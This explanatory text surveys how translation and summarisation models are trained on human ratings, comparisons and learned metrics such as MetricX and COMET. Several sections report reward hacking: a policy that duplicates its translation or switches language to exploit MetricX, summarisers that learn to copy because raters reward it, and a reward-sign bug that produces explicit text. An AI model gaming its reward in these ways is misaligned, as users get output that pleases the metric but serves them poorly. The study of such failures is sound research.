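Words with small spelling differences still counted as matches. During training, the model produced several translations of each title, and those with "candado" in the right place received higher rewards than those with "cerradura". Rewarding each word guides the model much more precisely than a star rating for the whole title. It also lets the model try new translations, because a program can check any of them against the query.

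A model trained on this reward alone would learn to output only the query, so the researchers combined the reward with imitation of the recorded translations.

| Training | BLEU | Query words found in titles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None on product titles | 28.4 | 46.0% |
| Imitating clicked translations | 34.4 | 63.2% |
| Imitation and word-matching reward | 34.5 | 68.1% |

Most of the improvement again came from imitation. Training on the reward added about 0.1 to BLEU and five percentage points to the share of query words, which the reward directly targeted. It improved some word choices, such as "brochas" for make-up brushes, where the starting model had written "galletas" (biscuits). But in the same title the model translated "foundation" as "fundación", which means a charitable institution. In another title, for shoe boxes for men and women, it picked up the word "para" (for) from the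 query and left out the mention of women.

The clicks only determined which titles were included in the data, and the reward came from the query. A user may well have clicked because of the price, but the query still showed what that user called the product.

### Five-point ratings and comparisons

The eBay results left open whether translation ratings are always unreliable or whether eBay had collected them badly. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested this under better conditions. They showed translations of German sentences from TED talks to university students fluent in German and English. Sixteen students rated 800 translations from 1 to 5. Another 14 saw the same translations in 400 pairs and chose the better one in each pair, or neither. Some items appeared twice so that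 the researchers could check whether each student judged them the same way both times.

| | Ratings | Standardised ratings | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Agreement with own earlier answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 again means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Unlike Fleiss' kappa, the version used for ratings treats a one-point difference as less serious than a four-point difference.

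Raters agreed with one another about equally often whether they were rating translations or comparing them. They were more consistent with themselves when making comparisons, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance. They found comparisons slightly easier, scoring them 5.7 on a scale where 10 meant very easy, against 4.8 for ratings. People who gave ratings struggled to weigh different kinds of error against one another, while those who made comparisons struggled with pairs that were similar or equally bad.

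Standardising the ratings corrects for people who use the scale differently. From each rating, one subtracts that rater's average and divides by that rater's standard deviation. Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same four translations:

| Translation | Ana | Ben | Ana, standardised | Ben, standardised | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | 5 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| X | 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
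| Y | 4 | 2 | −1.00 | −0.45 | −0.72 |
| Z | 4 | 1 | −1.00 | −1.34 | −1.17 |

Ana's average is 4.5 and her standard deviation is 0.5. Ben's are 2.5 and 1.12. They rate every translation differently, but both rate W and X above Y and Z. A 4 is Ana's lowest rating and Ben's highest, so standardising turns it into −1.00 for Ana and 1.34 for Ben. Standardising matters most when raters see different translations. If only Ana had rated Y and only Ben had rated X, Y would lead by 4 to 3 on raw ratings, but X would lead by 0.45 to −1.00 on standardised ones.

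Standardising assumes that the translations each person rated were about equally good on average. If Ana's were better than Ben's, it would remove that difference from the ratings. It also doesn't correct for a rater who gives the same translation a 2 one day and a 4 the next, which is why the students' agreement with their own earlier ratings stayed at 0.40.

### Training on the students' judgements

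Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model to predict each translation's average standardised rating, using squared error as the loss, and another on the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula. To prevent overfitting, they trained both models on 90,000 BLEU-scored translations of other texts as well as the students' judgments.

They used both models to adapt a general German–English system to TED talks. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with simulated judgements that came from BLEU and contained no human error.

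| Source of the reward | BLEU, students' judgements | BLEU, simulated judgements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| The 800 scores themselves | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |

A reward model helped because it could score new translations, whereas the 800 scores alone applied only to translations the students had seen. The students' ratings worked almost as well as error-free ones, so human ratings need not fail as they did at eBay. Raters gave usable ratings when they had instructions and only the translation to judge. The gain of 1.1 points was still a small part of what was possible, since scoring every new translation against its reference raised BLEU to 32.5.

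Ratings worked better than comparisons here, the opposite of what Christiano and colleagues had found for simulated robots. The gap was just as large with simulated judgements, so unreliable raters cannot be the main explanation. The set-up may explain part of the gap, because the same 800 translations gave 800 ratings but only 400 comparisons. The simulated comparisons also separated good translations from bad ones only weakly. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert BLEU scores between 0 and 1 into probabilities, which gave even a perfect translation only a 73% chance of beating a worthless one.

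The training algorithm may also have favoured ratings over comparisons, because it measured each translation's reward against a running average over all sentences. A reward model trained on ratings can learn that one sentence's translation is good and another's is bad. A model trained on comparisons between translations of the same sentence gets no direct evidence of this, so part of its reward may have been noise. GRPO would avoid this problem because it compares outputs only within a prompt.

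The study is therefore weak evidence that ratings are better in general. It covered one language pair and about 30 students, the advantage was 0.3 BLEU points, and no people evaluated the final translations. It is stronger evidence that comparisons are not necessarily more reliable, and that ratings are worth considering when raters have clear instructions and researchers can standardise the results.

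### Later evidence

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) suggests that what people are asked to do with two translations matters more than whether they see them side by side. The same three professional translators judged each text in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of the two. The table shows how far they agreed on which translation was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

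| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marking errors, one translation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choosing the better translation | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Marking errors, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Choosing the better of two translations barely improved agreement, though it cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations. Marking errors in two translations side by side helped more, at least for German. Translators who saw one translation at a time often flagged a mistake in one and missed the same mistake in another. For Chinese, they marked shared errors consistently 27% of the time when they saw one translation and 68% when they saw both. All the pairs came from systems of similar quality, where agreement is hardest to reach. The researchers were evaluating translations and did not train a system on the results. Developers also use professional error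 marks to train automatic metrics.

Work on chatbots has focused on what comparisons between answers leave out, such as how much each improvement matters. Suppose one model corrects dangerous medical advice on one prompt, and another improves the wording on two. The second model wins two comparisons to one, even though the medical correction may matter more. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm that learns only which answer is better can always find the model people would prefer, because two people can agree on every comparison and still disagree about which prompts matter most.

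They therefore asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. Giving an amount took only 6–10% longer than making a plain comparison. In a test with two models that differed on three prompts, training on the amounts favoured the rater's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for plain comparisons. In full training, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often, but training on the amounts did better on important prompts and worse on matters of style. The payments were hypothetical, so raters may have overstated what they would pay. Raters also judged two answers together, so the results support graded comparisons but provide little evidence about ratings of single answers.

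A simpler kind of grading asks whether an answer is slightly or significantly better. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how developers build this into the Bradley–Terry loss, for example by requiring a larger gap in score when the preference is strong:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − margin)

When the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the other, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training continues to push the two scores apart.

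Ratings and comparisons can also serve different purposes in one project. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) consider how to find the best few items in a large pool with a limited number of judgements. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, and most comparisons would be wasted on items with no chance of being selected. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings quickly identify promising items but are poor at separating items of similar quality. Their method therefore tends to start with ratings and move to comparisons among the leading candidates. In simulations, it selected better items than the existing methods they tested. They did not train a model on the judgements, but a developer might reasonably make the same switch if a model's early outputs range from useless to good and its later ones are all fairly good.

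## Translation trained on learned quality scores

The star ratings on eBay failed partly because nobody had told users what the stars meant. Recent translation systems learn indirectly from professional translators who follow detailed instructions. The professionals mark errors in a collection of translations, and developers train a model to predict the resulting scores. They then train the translation system to produce translations with good predicted scores.

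### Marking errors by severity

The professionals use a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They highlight each error, label it with a category such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and decide how serious it is. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, proposed the weights that became the default:

| Error | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Major | 5 |
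| Minor | 1 |
| Minor punctuation | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |
| Text too garbled to mark single errors | 25 |

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and found that 5 gave the best balance between telling systems apart and ranking them consistently. A rater marks at most five errors in a segment, usually a sentence, so scores run from 0 for a perfect translation to 25. A punctuation error counts as major if it changes the meaning, such as a missing comma in "Let's eat, grandma".

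Suppose a German sentence means "The committee rejected the proposal on Tuesday", and a system translates it as "The committee approved the proposal in Tuesday", without a full stop. One rater marks "approved" as a major error (5 points), "in" as a minor error (1 point) and the missing full stop as a minor punctuation error (0.1 points), for a total of 6.1. A second rater misses the punctuation error and gives 6. A third marks "in" as a major error and gives 10.1. The final score is the average, 7.4, and lower scores are better. "On Tuesday members voted the plan down" might get 1 point, for using "members" instead of "the committee". BLEU ranked a very similar pair of translations in the opposite order.

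Freitag and colleagues had professionals re-rate translations from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which had already collected scores from 0 to 100. For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers had ranked a human translation last of the nine they rated. The professionals ranked both human translations above every machine translation. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd workers did.

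Professional raters also differ in strictness. The strictest rater for Chinese to English gave 1.8 times as many points as the most lenient, although they had similar workloads. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking needs about 950 rated segments per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English. Professionals can rate that many for an occasional evaluation, but reinforcement learning can require scores for millions of translations.

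In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues (2026) collected scores from 0 to 100 for 5,000 translations into Malayalam and asked raters to add a short remark, such as "Missed some parts". The remarks give a model some information about the error without requiring raters to mark its exact position or learn a long list of categories.

### Learning to predict the scores

COMET, a model that Rei and colleagues introduced in 2020, predicts human scores. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains that COMET uses a multilingual language model to convert the source, the translation and a reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Another network turns these into a score. Related models such as CometKiwi are quality estimation metrics, which need only the source and the translation, so they can score translations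 of any text, including texts that nobody has translated before.

Google's MetricX also predicts human quality ratings, using the MQM scale. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) first trained it on ratings from 0 to 100, which were noisy but covered nearly 50 language pairs. They then trained it mainly on MQM scores, which were better but covered only four pairs. Training on MQM scores alone made the metric worse at other languages, so they mixed in one 0-to-100 rating for every four MQM scores. Only some training examples included a reference translation, so the model can score translations with or without one.

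Human ratings contain few examples of very bad translations. In one test, a version of MetricX without the mixed-in ratings scored an empty translation as worse than a real one only 51% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers therefore created artificial examples with suitable scores, including empty texts, gibberish, fluent but unrelated sentences and translations with the end cut off. Training on both these examples and the ordinary ratings raised accuracy to 97% for empty translations and from 69% to 96% for incomplete ones. The artificial examples did not include copies of the source or translations into the wrong language.

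### TranslateGemma

In January 2026 Google released TranslateGemma, a set of translation models based on its general Gemma 3 models. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training. The first was supervised fine-tuning, mostly on translations by a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It translated each text 128 times, and MetricX selected the best versions. The second was reinforcement learning with five reward signals:

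- MetricX scored the whole translation without a reference.
- AutoMQM, a language model fine-tuned on professional MQM ratings, marked individual errors and their severity.
- ChrF measured how many short character sequences the translation shared with a reference, which was itself machine-made.
- A language model marked phrases that a native speaker would not use, unless the source was equally unnatural.
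- A general reward model covered other abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions.

AutoMQM takes its approach from *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023). Like the naturalness check, it identifies which words are at fault. The training algorithm gives every word the same advantage, based on a score for the whole translation, and then adds the penalties for individual words. For example, if each word in a good translation has an advantage of 2 and AutoMQM marks one word as a major error, worth −5, that word ends up at −3 while the others stay at 2. Without the penalty, training would have made the wrong word more likely along with the right ones. After adding the penalties, the algorithm normalises the combined advantages across a batch of translations.

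TranslateGemma's score on the automatic metric MetricX improved for all 55 language pairs. The average for the largest model, with 27 billion parameters (27B), fell from 4.04 to 3.09 (lower is better). Google also had professional translators rate translations for ten language pairs using MQM. The same person rated all the systems' translations of a given document, so a strict rater could not put one system at a disadvantage.

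| Language pair | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to Italian | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| English to German | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| English to Marathi | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| English to Korean | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| English to Swahili | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| English to Chinese | 6.3 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| English to Serbian | 8.7 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
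| Czech to German | 10.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| Japanese to English | 13.4 | 15.7 | 11.6 |

The 27B model was better than Gemma 3 on seven pairs, about equal on the two pairs into German, and worse on Japanese to English, where it mistranslated more names but made fewer errors of other kinds. Its average score over the ten pairs was 9% lower than Gemma 3's (lower is better), whereas its MetricX score over 55 pairs was 24% lower. These results reflect both stages of training, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

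The 12B model scored better on MetricX than the much larger Gemma 3 27B (3.60 against 4.04, where lower is better), but professionals found it worse on seven of the ten pairs. The evaluations used different texts and languages, which may explain part of the disagreement, but a developer relying on MetricX could easily have chosen the wrong model.

### Why the reward is a poor test

A metric's score is the sum of a translation's quality and the metric's error, so training favours translations that the metric overrates as well as good ones. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, translations that score 2 points above average will be only 1 point better on average, and the other point will be error. In reinforcement learning, error can make up a larger share of the gain if the policy learns to exploit the metric's errors.

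The usual safeguard is to test with a different metric. Google also used COMET, which was not among the rewards. COMET scores improved for every size of model, and the 12B model scored slightly higher than Gemma 3 27B, at 83.5 against 83.1. But COMET, like MetricX, learned from WMT ratings, so it may share some of MetricX's errors. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls this problem metric interference and shows that choosing translations with one metric also distorts the scores of related metrics. MetricX had even more influence on TranslateGemma, because it selected the fine-tuning examples before serving as a reward and then as a test.

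### Exploiting quality estimation metrics

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, studied what happens when a quality estimation metric is the only reward. They wanted to improve translation between languages with few reference translations, so they trained on untranslated text. In one example, a model had to translate into Chinese a sentence about the head of the doorbell company Ring, who founded it after being unable to hear the doorbell from a workshop in the garage. MetricX gave these scores, where 0 is perfect and a single major error should cost 5:

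| Output | MetricX score |
| --- | --- |
| An English paraphrase of the sentence | 0.66 |
| A Japanese translation | 3.59 |
| A Chinese translation that invents facts about the company | 3.70 |

An exact copy of the source could get a perfect score. One small model learned to write its translation twice, with the words "Chinese translation" in between. MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference, and Liu and colleagues think it treated the second copy as a reference that the first matched. Juraska and colleagues had found that MetricX-24 detected simple repetition 99% of the time, but the extra words may have made this version harder to detect.

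Training a model called LLaMAX with MetricX as the only reward raised the share of its translations in the wrong language from 8% to 92%. TranslateGemma may have been less prone to this error because ChrF compared its output with a reference in the right language, and a copy of the source would usually have little in common with that reference.

Liu and colleagues' method, WALAR, adds two checks to the reward. The first uses a program that identifies languages and gives any output in the wrong language the lowest possible reward, −25. Outputs that mix languages can pass this check, so a second program removes words from other languages before the translation is scored.

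The other check compares the words of the source and the translation. A multilingual model represents each word in context as a list of numbers, and the program pairs words whose lists are similar. It then calculates

precision = pairs / words in the translation

recall = pairs / words in the source

alignment = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Alignment falls when a translation adds content, which lowers precision, or omits content, which lowers recall. A ten-word translation with nine words paired to words in a ten-word source has an alignment of 0.90. If the policy adds five words that match nothing in the source, precision falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and alignment falls to 0.72. A translation that stops after five words, all of them paired, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5, so its alignment is 0.67.

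For outputs in the right language, the full reward is

reward = 20 × alignment − MetricX score

The five extra words therefore incur a 3.6-point penalty, so they help only if they improve the MetricX score by more than that. The check may also penalise a good free translation whose words don't match the source one by one.

The researchers trained LLaMAX with GRPO, using eight translations of each sentence. The table shows the effect of adding the checks one at a time. The BLEU and xCOMET scores are for translation from seven languages, including English, Arabic and Swahili. xCOMET is related to COMET, and the researchers gave the lowest xCOMET score to outputs in the wrong language.

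| Reward | Wrong language | Average length | BLEU | xCOMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 8% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX only | 92% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| With language check | 4% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| With both checks | 4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

Lengths are in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes, and the reference translations averaged 62. With only the language check, the policy still wrote translations that were too long. Its BLEU score was lower than before training, but it scored slightly higher on xCOMET than the version with both checks. Although BLEU doesn't measure meaning, it revealed a problem here that xCOMET, the learned metric, did not. The researchers therefore used BLEU to decide how much weight to give word alignment.

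Across all 1,414 language directions tested, WALAR raised LLaMAX's BLEU score from 17.3 to 19.5. LLaMAX's average score from a Gemini judge rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. Fine-tuning LLaMAX on the best of 32 translations, chosen with the same reward, raised BLEU only to 18.8. WALAR also raised the smallest TranslateGemma model's BLEU score from 16.0 to 17.0. None of these models matched NLLB, an older specialised translation model with only 1.3 billion parameters, which scored 24.3 BLEU.

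Native speakers compared LLaMAX's translations before and after WALAR training, without knowing which was which. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translations in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The remaining cases were ties. This is good evidence of real improvement in those two directions, but the others have only automatic scores.

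### Retraining the reward model

WALAR's checks target errors its developers had already seen. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead retrained the reward model as the policy changed. The team, at the video company Bilibili, wanted to improve Qwen2.5-7B's translations of informal Chinese subtitles into English. They trained the reward model to score translations by GPT-4o, a much larger model, above Qwen2.5-7B's, and it did so 99.5% of the time.

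The reward model worked badly as a fixed reward. The scores it gave rose steadily, but the policy began to translate lines that did not exist and ended up worse than a model that had only imitated GPT-4o. According to GPT-4o's grades, quality improved at first and then declined. The reward model had learned to tell two particular systems apart, which was of little use once the policy no longer wrote like the original Qwen model.

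RIVAL alternates between two steps. It trains the reward model to score GPT-4o's translations above the policy's latest ones, with some older translations mixed in, and then trains the policy against the updated reward model. As with continuous feedback on Atari games, the reward model can learn to penalise new faults such as invented lines.

| Training | GPT-4o's grade | CometKiwi |
| --- | --- | --- |
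| Original Qwen model | 3.13 | 64.0 |
| Imitating GPT-4o | 3.46 | 65.9 |
| First round | 3.26 | 65.2 |
| Second round | 3.68 | 66.3 |
| Third round | 3.53 | 66.5 |

GPT-4o's grade fell in the third round while CometKiwi's score kept rising. GPT-4o may give higher grades to translations like its own, but CometKiwi's scores are also unreliable for informal language. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) compared CometKiwi's scores with human ratings of 1,444 translations of Chinese social media posts and found a correlation of only 0.21. For xCOMET the correlation was 0.06.

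Li and colleagues suspected that a reward based only on preferences left the policy too much freedom. In experiments on WMT texts, they trained the reward model to predict BLEU scores as well, so that it could estimate a translation's overlap with a reference without seeing the reference. After three rounds of Chinese-to-English training, BLEU was 33.4 with this addition and 26.7 without it. CometKiwi scores were almost the same, at 73.6 and 73.3. The addition clearly kept the wording closer to the references, but these results don't show whether readers would prefer the resulting translations.

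RIVAL can respond to errors that nobody predicted, whereas WALAR needs a separate check for each kind of error. But RIVAL needs a better translator to compare the policy with, and one may not exist for many of the languages in WALAR's experiments.

### Metrics and reward models

MetricX was built to evaluate translations. Google and Liu's group used it as a reward without changing its basic design. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that evaluation metrics and reward models generally do the same job. Both predict how good people would find an output, and both can learn to rely on irrelevant features such as length. But researchers in the two fields use different terms and rarely build on each other's work.

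Gehrmann examined citations in papers on metrics and papers on reward models, using up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of citations were to papers in the other field, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other reward-model papers. These figures are approximate because a program classified the cited papers by looking for words such as "metric" and "reward".

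Two small experiments tested whether the fields could learn from each other. The first used a benchmark for reward models, in which a model must pick the translation that people rated higher. Its creators had tested large language models but no translation metrics. Gehrmann added CometKiwi, a metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, and tested it on the difficult pairs:

| Model | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
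| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

CometKiwi did best for English to Chinese and almost matched the leader for English to German, but was last for both pairs into English. On average it scored about four points below the large models. That is impressive for its size and age, and the original comparison should have included it, but this result does not show that translation metrics are better overall.

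The second experiment asked language models whether an article supported the claims in a summary. Their answers had a correlation of at most 0.50 with people's judgements, compared with 0.59 for a metric trained for the task. But that metric was trained on judgements from the same dataset, so part of its advantage may have come from fitting those raters' habits. Gehrmann also notes that other studies have reached conflicting results on whether language models or specialised metrics are better at such tasks.

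There is a stronger case for sharing methods than for sharing models. Metric researchers have long studied how to choose expert raters, handle ties and check whether the size of a score is meaningful, whereas benchmarks for reward models mostly test only whether the better output gets the higher score. RIVAL's first reward model would have done extremely well on such a test with its original data.

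Gehrmann nevertheless wants the fields to remain separate, partly because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If everyone trained and tested on the same few models, systems could all acquire the same faults without any test revealing them. Metrics and reward models also have different purposes. A metric should measure a clearly defined quality in the same way for every organisation, so that results are comparable, while a reward model may also have to reflect one developer's decisions, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse.

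## Summarisation

Researchers who wanted a reward for summaries started with far fewer ratings than the large professional collections used to train translation metrics such as MetricX. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used 2,500 summaries that crowd workers had rated for an earlier project. They covered 500 news articles, each with four summaries by machines and one by a person. Five workers scored each summary −1, 0 or 1 for overall quality, and its rating was the average.

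### Replacing ROUGE

Most researchers who trained summarisers by reinforcement learning used ROUGE as the reward. Like BLEU, ROUGE can rank whole systems fairly well, but reinforcement learning depends on telling a good summary from a mediocre one of the same article. Böhm and colleagues tested how well each reward picked out good summaries. They counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it was one of the best two for its article.

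| Reward | Correlation with ratings | Share of its picks that were good | Share of good summaries it picked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 39% | 43% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.26 | 41% | 44% |
| Learned from ratings | 0.49 | 54% | 60% |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.51 | 56% | 61% |

The learned rewards used BERT, an existing language model, to turn the article and the summary into lists of numbers, and a small network to turn those numbers into a score. They still made many mistakes, but they beat ROUGE without needing a human-written summary of the article.

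Both learned rewards come from the same ratings, but for the last row the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons between summaries of the same article and used the Bradley–Terry formula. This worked slightly better, whereas ratings had worked better in the translation experiment with students. No rater compared two summaries here, so the difference comes from the training method, not the raters.

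The researchers then used the comparison-based reward to train one system that selects sentences and another that also rewrites them. They changed little in the second system except the reward. Three people rated its summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. The average was 2.20 with the learned reward and 1.75 with ROUGE as the reward, although the ROUGE-1 score fell from 40.9 to 39.2. Some errors remained, such as a summary in which the boxer Floyd Mayweather promised to be on time for a fight, when in the article his opponent did. The new reward could not have corrected this, because the part that rewrote sentences had not been trained on it.

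### A policy that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using up to 60,000 human judgements per task. Reddit users often end a long post with their own short summary, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read).

Raters chose the best of four summaries, and the reward model used an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula:

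P(i is chosen) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

A summary that scores 1 against three that score 0 should therefore win 48% of the time.

Raters preferred the trained policy's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news, but the policy mostly copied. It took 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries directly from the source text. A rule that copied the first three sentences of the source beat the policy 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

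The policy copied selectively. It started its summary with the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi". The original GPT-2 also skipped greetings, so the policy may not have learned this from human feedback.

Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the researchers told raters to penalise information that was not in the text but did not mention copying. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from the policy, and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only supported statements. They also trained a policy that first imitated human-written summaries and then learned from feedback. It copied far less, but only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate, because it often swapped names or ran sentences together.

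Raters preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, and accuracy doesn't explain why. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters mainly checked for copying, which is much quicker than checking what a paraphrase means. If so, the policy learned to copy because raters rewarded it.

The researchers noticed the problem too late partly because they were collecting judgements continuously. By the time they identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. A fault in any part of the system also stopped all of it. Still, raters preferred the summaries produced with continuous collection about two-thirds of the time over those from a policy trained only on judgements collected beforehand. Results varied a lot between runs, however. On Reddit, the policy trained on 60,000 judgements beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the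 time. The researchers concluded that collecting judgements in large batches would be a better compromise.

A different failure in the same project came from a programming error. In one of the other tasks, GPT-2 had to continue a passage from a book in a positive and happy way, and the instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. One night a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so that the policy was in effect maximising

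−r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The penalty still kept the text fluent, but the reward now favoured whatever raters liked least. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to halt training, like the cord Toyota assembly-line workers can pull when they see a fault.

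### Closer work with raters

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, set out to fix the problem with raters. They hired people through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers. New raters practised on a shared set of comparisons and saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They could ask questions in a chat room or during office hours.

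Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are hard to notice after reading the post. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that raters understood the task better than the researchers, but the similar rates suggest that most of the remaining disagreement came from the difficulty of the comparisons. Across the whole training set, raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. Taking the majority view of three raters would have increased this by about five percentage points, but the researchers usually preferred to spend the money on three different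 comparisons. Discarding the answers of less reliable raters made the reward model worse.

The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. The posts came from a filtered set of about 123,000, each with a human-written summary of 24 to 48 tokens. Roughly two-thirds were about relationships. The researchers avoided training on news because copying the start of a news article already works well as a summary.

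"Learning to summarize from human feedback" trained models with 1.3 billion (1.3B) and 6.7 billion (6.7B) parameters. Each was first fine-tuned on the human-written summaries with supervised learning. The policy and the reward model both started from this fine-tuned model, and PPO's value model started from the reward model. Ziegler's group had used one network for the policy and the value model. Using separate networks led to higher rewards, because early updates to the value model could no longer damage the policy.

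The researchers then used PPO to train the policy on a million summaries, with a penalty coefficient β of 0.05. The 1.3B policy ended up 18 nats from its starting point, so the penalty reduced its average reward by 0.9 points. Best-of-n would need well over 100 million samples to move that far. Yet when best-of-n and PPO had the same average reward, their summaries were of similar quality, even though PPO had moved further. Some of PPO's movement therefore seems to bring no benefit.

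### Results on posts and news

Raters preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. For the 6.7B policy, the figure was about 70%. Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7, and gave the top score to 45% of the 6.7B policy's summaries, 23% of the human-written ones and 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size. The largest improvement was in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary includes.

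Beating these human-written summaries is a weak test of the policy, because Reddit users write them quickly for other readers and many are poor. A fairer test would compare the policy with a model trained to imitate the same raters' best work, but Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect enough of it. The project had already used thousands of hours of raters' time, and reinforcement learning for the 6.7B model took the equivalent of running one graphics processor for about 320 days. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later reproduced the work with openly available models and also found that larger models gained more.

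The researchers also tested the policies on news articles, without any further training. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7:

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written | 314 | 5.54 |
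| T5, a larger model supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Human feedback on summaries of Reddit posts also improved the model's summaries of news articles. These were nearly as good as those of a model trained on news, which wrote much longer summaries.

The article's first three sentences again scored higher than the human-written summary, this time with well-trained raters. Their extra length explains most of the lead, but the researchers estimated that they would still score 5.68 at the length of the human-written summaries. The researchers examined 20 cases in which raters had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. News sites had published these summaries as highlights for readers who could already see the headline,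 so the summaries were never meant to stand alone.

The raters' preference for copied news in 2019 may therefore have been partly reasonable. The same can't be said for Reddit. Raters in 2019 preferred the first three sentences of a post to the human-written summary 97% of the time, but simple copying did badly when Stiennon's raters judged Reddit summaries.

### Longer summaries

The policies trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries than the people or the supervised models did. A longer summary can include more, so raters may prefer it even if it is no better written. To separate the two effects, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model of the form

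P(A beats B) = σ(q_A − q_B + c × log(length of A / length of B))

where q is the quality of each system and c measures how much raters favour length. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero and leaves the difference in quality. Suppose that c is 1 and that a policy wins 70% of the time with summaries 27% longer than its rival's. At equal length it would win 65% of the time.

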